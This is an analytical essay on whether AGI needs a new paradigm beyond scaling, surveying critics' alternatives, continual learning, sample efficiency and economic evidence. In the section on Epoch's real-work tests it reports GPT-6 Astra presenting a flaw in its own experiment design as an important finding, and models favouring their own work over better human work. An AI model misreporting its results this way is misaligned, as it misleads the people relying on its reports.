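Suppose a company trains a larger transformer by the usual method and runs 100,000 copies of it as researchers. The copies invent a network that learns continuously from its own experience and no longer needs a stock of text. That network is a new paradigm by the replacement and new-source tests, but the company only scaled up what it already had. The people who said a new paradigm was needed and those who said scaling was enough to get there would both be right.

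The dispute would then be about whether present models are good enough to find the missing idea. In mathematics, models have found arguments that experts had missed for decades. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in deep learning, where people have often overlooked simple insights for years. He writes that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

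Results are easier to check in mathematics than in AI research. A computer can check a finished proof with little compute, but someone who proposes a new way of training has to train a model to find out whether it works. If the advantage appears only at large scale, as much of the transformer's did, the test takes a lot of compute. Thousands of AI researchers could then be waiting for the same chips. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments, or any other bottleneck, would stop progress at Anthropic within a year. But its view changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

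Improving training data may be easier to automate than inventing a new kind of network. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data came from work that automated researchers could do by trial and error, such as filtering text in different ways and comparing the resulting models. They also found that the gains from better data and better model recipes were mostly independent, so AI could improve the data without waiting for a new network design. Such progress would fit the steady-invention reading, and it could be very fast without producing anything critics would call a new paradigm.

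AI-made inventions would also make the steady-invention reading even harder to refute, because a radical discovery could count as a return on earlier scaling. Separating scaling from invention would then require knowing whether a person or an AI proposed an idea and how much compute it took to find. OpenAI has not said which parts of its recent designs came from AI. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI at Anthropic could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

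## What critics say is missing, and what they would build instead

AI systems may one day find a better way to learn, but several researchers think they already know roughly what it is. They disagree about what current models lack and how much of the present method to keep.

### LeCun: predicting in an abstract space

LeCun's main complaint is that language models learn from text. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that in July he still considered them useful, but thought they would not lead to real intelligence. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* summarizes his September talk as arguing that AI will never master the physical world with language and tokens alone. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to build world models, which predict what happens next in a physical scene. Its chief executive, quoted in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion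 funding*, says it will start with fundamental research and doesn't expect a quick product.

An obvious way to build a world model is to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel. But most pixels are irrelevant or impossible to predict. A model of a street would spend much of its capacity on how leaves move in the wind. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), leaves such details out:

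1. An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. A predictor takes the embedding and a possible action, and predicts the embedding of the next image.
3. Training compares this prediction with the encoder's embedding of the image that actually came next.

*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the loss for a robot version, which in simplified form is:

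loss = (predicted embedding − actual embedding)² + λ × penalty for collapse

The penalty is meant to stop the encoder from giving every image the same embedding. That would make every prediction perfect, but the embeddings would contain no information about the images. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls this failure representation collapse. To plan, the system predicts the results of many possible action sequences and picks the one that ends closest to the embedding of its goal.

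So far, JEPA's best results are in efficiency. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that one JEPA plans a robot's action in about 16 seconds, while a comparable system that generates pixels takes about 4 minutes. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, trained a JEPA of only 15 million parameters on a single chip in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks and performed about as well on a range of simple control tasks. These are small tasks, though, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's own circle in May found that current models are brittle.

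Language models have improved at controlling robots. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic also says, in an announcement quoted by thezvi, that Fable 5.2 beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots. These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that the language-model approach can't cope with the physical world, but they don't show that his own approach is wrong. Fable learns from images as well as text, the robot was simulated, and a JEPA might still prove cheaper or more reliable.

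Other world models still generate images. PAN 2, an open model from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal representation and then turns them back into video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that this lets people check its predictions against what really happens.

### Sutton and Silver: learning from experience

Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks language models are a dead end. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people say and have no goal in the outside world, so nothing that happens can correct them. They also stop learning once developers release them.

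In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, propose agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. The reward would come from measurements of the world rather than a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. The user's feedback would determine which measurements count. Silver left Google DeepMind in early 2026 and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

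Silver's earlier systems are good evidence that it can work. AlphaZero learned Go entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had learned from human games. AlphaProof, which proves theorems, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. But a computer can check a Go game or a formal proof quickly and with certainty, whereas a business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and may do so for reasons that have little to do with the plan. Cotra describes the same difficulty in terms of long horizons.

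Reasoning models already learn from their own attempts, so the companies have adopted part of this programme. They disagree with Sutton about whether to start from human text. DeepSeek's method needed a base model that sometimes succeeded, and the model had acquired that ability from human text. Sutton regards starting this way as a distraction that better methods will overtake, as AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo. Outside games, nobody has yet shown that an agent can get as far without human text.

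### Marcus: neural networks joined to symbolic tools

Marcus thinks neural networks are good at recognising patterns but bad at reasoning reliably. He wants to combine them with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules as a calculator or proof checker does. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argued that pure scaling had failed and that longer reasoning would help mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of checked data.

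Marcus now says that the industry has partly adopted his approach. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that much of the improvement in 2026 probably came from code interpreters, automatic checking and the software around the model, and that this vindicates him.

Marcus has a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games with software that had it write each game's rules as a program, and OpenAI's recent mathematics relies on proof checkers. However, programming languages and proof checkers existed long before GPT-3. The main change since then is that neural networks have learned to use them, through more pretraining and reinforcement learning. The models also write many of the programs themselves, whereas experts had to write the rules for older symbolic systems. If letting a language model run code counts as a new paradigm, Marcus was right, but the change was small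 enough for the companies to make it without abandoning anything.

In the same post, Marcus also guessed that Claude Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. The index measures how often an AI system completes a real freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural drawing, at least as well as the professional a client paid for it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos, so 20% looks right as an upper limit and 10% looks too low. The best score has risen sixfold from 2.5% when the index came out, though some of the gain comes from better software around the models.

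### Byrnes and Sutskever: a better learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, bases his view on the human brain. In his account, most of the brain, including the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life. Genes largely fix a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies the rewards for such things as eating, company and curiosity. He thinks the learning part runs a fairly simple algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and that this algorithm, not today's language models, will lead to superintelligence.

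Byrnes has no working system that demonstrates this view, and he doesn't want one built soon because he thinks it would be dangerous. His evidence is the human brain. People developed science and law without an older civilisation to teach them or leave them books to imitate. He doubts that a system trained to imitate people could do something comparable over many generations.

Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, has a similar complaint but says much less about the solution. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does almost as well, and will probably have the better career. He said current models are an even more extreme case than the first student, because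 companies build their reinforcement learning around the tests they want to do well on.

One idea he discussed is a better value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going, so that a learner can recognise a mistake before seeing the final result. He suggested that emotions do this job in people. But he said that a value function mostly makes reinforcement learning more efficient. He had ideas about the deeper problem of generalisation but declined to discuss them, so outsiders can't evaluate them.

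If he is right, models should do much better on tests than on work that only loosely resembles them. LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes would predict much the same for different reasons, so evidence of such a gap wouldn't show whose explanation is correct.

### Continual learning

Nearly all these critics mention continual learning, the ability to keep what one learns on the job. A new employee is often not very useful for the first few months, then improves by learning how the office works and which mistakes to avoid. A language model can learn from the text of a conversation, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

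Patel popularized the complaint in a 2025 essay by imagining saxophone lessons that work the same way. A student tries to play once. The teacher then sends the student away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

The obvious solution is to keep training the model as people use it, but that causes two problems. One is catastrophic forgetting. Each update adjusts parameters that also store older knowledge, so learning new facts damages old ones. The other is that networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training an ordinary network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. It got 89% right on an early task but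 only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a far simpler network. Resetting a few of the least-used units at each step largely prevented the decline.

Researchers have made progress on reducing forgetting in language models. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a large bank of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. To teach it new facts, the researchers updated only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. Ordinary training on the new facts cut the model's score on older trivia questions by 89%. Their method taught it the new facts equally well and cut the trivia score by 11%.

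*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) has a model write study notes on a passage and then train on them. The model learned through reinforcement which kinds of notes worked. It could then answer 47% of questions about a passage it no longer had in view, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But it forgot earlier passages as it studied more of them. Both experiments were small and dealt mostly with facts, while learning a job also involves judgment, which is harder to test.

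Companies mostly rely on notes, which have worked better than the saxophone story suggests. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and built a working operating system from an empty folder. No copy had to remember the whole project, because each could see in the code what the others had done.

Byrnes argued in a 2026 post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, that this kind of memory has a limit. A person who spends years on a new subject forms new concepts and then builds further ones on them. A model with fixed parameters has to rebuild those concepts from its notes every time it starts. If he is right, models will be able to complete long projects of familiar kinds of work, but will get stuck when a project requires mastering something really new. The recent results in mathematics are some evidence against him, though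 even 88 hours is short compared with a research career.

Companies also have practical reasons not to let models keep learning. Running a different set of parameters for each customer would be much more expensive, and a developer would have to repeat its safety tests whenever a model changed. So the lack of continual learning in today's products doesn't show that companies don't know how to do it.

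### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a person or model learns from a given amount of experience. Chollet made it part of his definition of intelligence, and Sutskever treats it as one half of the generalisation problem. People and models are easiest to compare on language.

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so at most about 90 million by age thirteen. Rounding up to 100 million and counting 1.25 tokens per word gives 125 million tokens.

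| Learner | Tokens | Multiple of the child's |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen-year-old | 125 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 2,400 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 11,200 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 trillion | 136,000 |

The gap has grown because developers found it worthwhile to train on more text. But the comparison is unfair to the models. Trinity Large learned a great deal of law, chemistry and programming that no thirteen-year-old knows. The child also inherits a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, though the genome holds only about 750 million bytes, too few to contain much detailed knowledge.

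Children also learn from more than words. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes in total. At four bytes per token, Trinity Large's training text was about 7 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this count the child has had more data than the model. LeCun uses the figure to argue that text is too poor a source. It could equally mean that children learn less efficiently than they seem to. The comparison doesn't firmly support either conclusion, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what it saw a moment before, and children who are born blind still learn to speak and reason well.

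Brains may also get more from each word by doing more computation. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as Carlsmith estimates, it performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in thirteen years, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ for every token the child hears. Training Trinity Large took about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, about 40,000 times less. Most of the brain's computation goes into seeing, moving and other bodily functions, so the true ratio for language is much lower. Still, developers have had plenty of text and have tried to save compute, so nobody knows how data-efficient their methods would become if text were scarce and compute plentiful.

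The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest, asks researchers to train a model on no more than 100 million words. In 2023, on tests mostly of grammar and basic understanding, the winning entries scored higher than some models trained on trillions of words. So a network can learn the structure of a language from about as many words as a thirteen-year-old has heard, but it doesn't gain the common sense of a child that age.

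For general-purpose models, the two data-saving methods described earlier each reduce the data needed by a factor of about five. One combines heavier regularisation with averaging several models, and the other has another model rewrite the text. Closing a 136,000-fold gap would take more than seven separate fivefold gains, and the gains from these methods probably overlap.

Models learn much more efficiently after pretraining than during it. GPT-6 Astra learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people needed, and OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt praising how efficiently it learned. So the meta-learning Cotra expected, in which slow training produces a fast learner, has happened to some extent. It's still unclear how far it extends beyond short games with fixed rules.

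### What current systems still do badly

Tests on real work show some of the weaknesses the critics describe. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it.

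Some of the errors were of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still drew a cluttered chart, while a human designer drew a simple one.

Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

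These results fit Sutskever's diagnosis better than Marcus's original one. The models weren't failing at arithmetic or logic, and symbolic tools would not have caught the bad design of GPT-6 Astra's experiment. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) likewise calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and says its weak spots are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. But fixing this weakness may not take a new paradigm, because it is shrinking quickly. The best score rose 17 points in a month, and Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

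METR uses a benchmark to estimate the length of the programming tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the energy analyst and author Ramez Naam compares estimates from that benchmark with data on how AI companies' own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the staff data give a task length of about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjustments in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are about six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

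Part of this gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR's figures are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures reflect experts, the gap would shrink to a factor of three or four. Outsiders also don't know whether researchers keep the easier or the harder tasks for themselves. Naam found that, at 80% reliability, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied, which is a bigger problem for those who expect fast progress.

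The level of reliability required matters a great deal, as Marcus has long argued. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in any minute of a task. If it completes 80% of 16-minute tasks, it will complete about half of 50-minute tasks, and it will reach 99% only on tasks of about 43 seconds. Real failures are less regular, and people can rescue a task that is going wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

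### A check against the economy

AI models have not yet transformed the economy, whatever they can do in tests. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to its average annual growth since the Second World War. At that rate, output per hour doubles in about 33 years. Cotra's threshold for transformative AI was economic growth of about 30% a year, which would double output in less than three years.

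Official figures may understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. That correction would be far too small to change the conclusion. Unemployment was also low, at about 4.1%, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026), which attributes some of the year's new jobs to data centre construction.

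Even so, in an Epoch AI survey published in August, one in five US workers said that AI now does at least one task they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. But a job consists of many tasks. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person does the rest, that person can produce at most ten times as much. If AI does half, the limit is twice as much. The economist Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents may spend the time giving better advice, which keeps the lawyer employed and may hardly show in the output figures.

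Slow economic growth is weak evidence that a new paradigm is needed, because businesses would take years to reorganise around even a perfect model, and many of the best models are only months old. But slow growth does rule out the claim that scaling has already produced transformative AI.

### What researchers think

The survey that sceptics cite most often appeared in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. It had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

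The question's wording leaves unclear what respondents meant by scaling. Both someone who thinks deep learning is a mistake and someone who expects a larger GPT-4 to fall short but thinks ten more years of improvements will be enough could have answered "unlikely". The question also asked about AGI, and a system could be transformative without being fully general. The report came out a month before o3, so it can't reflect what reasoning models or the better base models of 2026 have done since.

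A later panel's forecasts suggest that experts have underestimated the present approach in at least one field, mathematics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI researchers, economists and other specialists, and the median expert gave about a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Experts may still be right that something is missing for AGI, but the AAAI figure would be stronger evidence if researchers had a better record of predicting what scaled-up systems would do.

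Company leaders have also become more open to new ideas. Altman is betting on a new architecture, and Marcus says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind no longer believes in pure scaling. Few leaders in the field still defend pure scaling, so those who agree with Marcus on that point may not share his view of what should replace it.

### Would needing a new paradigm mean a long wait?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI. He denies that this makes AGI distant. His estimate of the delay uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has gone on for a certain time will probably go on for about as long again. In the form that reproduces his numbers, if the last comparable advance was T years ago:

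chance of waiting more than x years = T ÷ (T + x)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance that another advance of that size comes within three years is 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25%. The table extends the calculation to later years and to a more fundamental advance than he considers.

| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
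| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% column, which is enough for his argument that nobody can safely ignore AGI. The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. The result also depends heavily on how far back the field has to go, and the critics disagree about that. Alexander regards the rule as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of researchers is growing fast and AI systems are beginning to help them.

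His other argument is that new paradigms continue an existing trend. Developers stay with a method while it turns more compute into better results. When it stops working, they spend a few months trying existing alternatives, then resume scaling from where they left off. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the chips to scale a new method.

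The arrival of reasoning models fits this account well. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat from 2023 to early 2026, but its models kept improving because the company had found something else to scale. The transformer fits less well, since LSTMs were still improving when developers switched to it because it was a better design.

Alexander's own list of discoveries also has a 43-year gap, between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. For most of that time, researchers had much of the right idea but lacked the computing power and data to make it work. That partly supports him, since computing power is no longer scarce in the same way. But it also shows that decades can pass before anyone can tell that an idea is good. A laboratory choosing between LeCun's, Sutton's and Byrnes's proposals today would have only small experiments to go on, and those are a poor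 guide to what happens at scale.

A new method may also need real-world experience, which takes time to collect however many chips are available. JEPA can learn from existing video, but an agent that learns from the results of its own actions over months can't do so in a week unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace the real world. If the new method needs that experience and no such simulation exists, progress would pause for longer than Alexander expects.

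If Byrnes is right, the error would be in the other direction. Cotra's unadjusted estimate of the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32 is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anthropic's largest training runs may have exceeded. A company that discovered how the brain learns would already have far more compute than it needed, and would progress much faster than the old trend.
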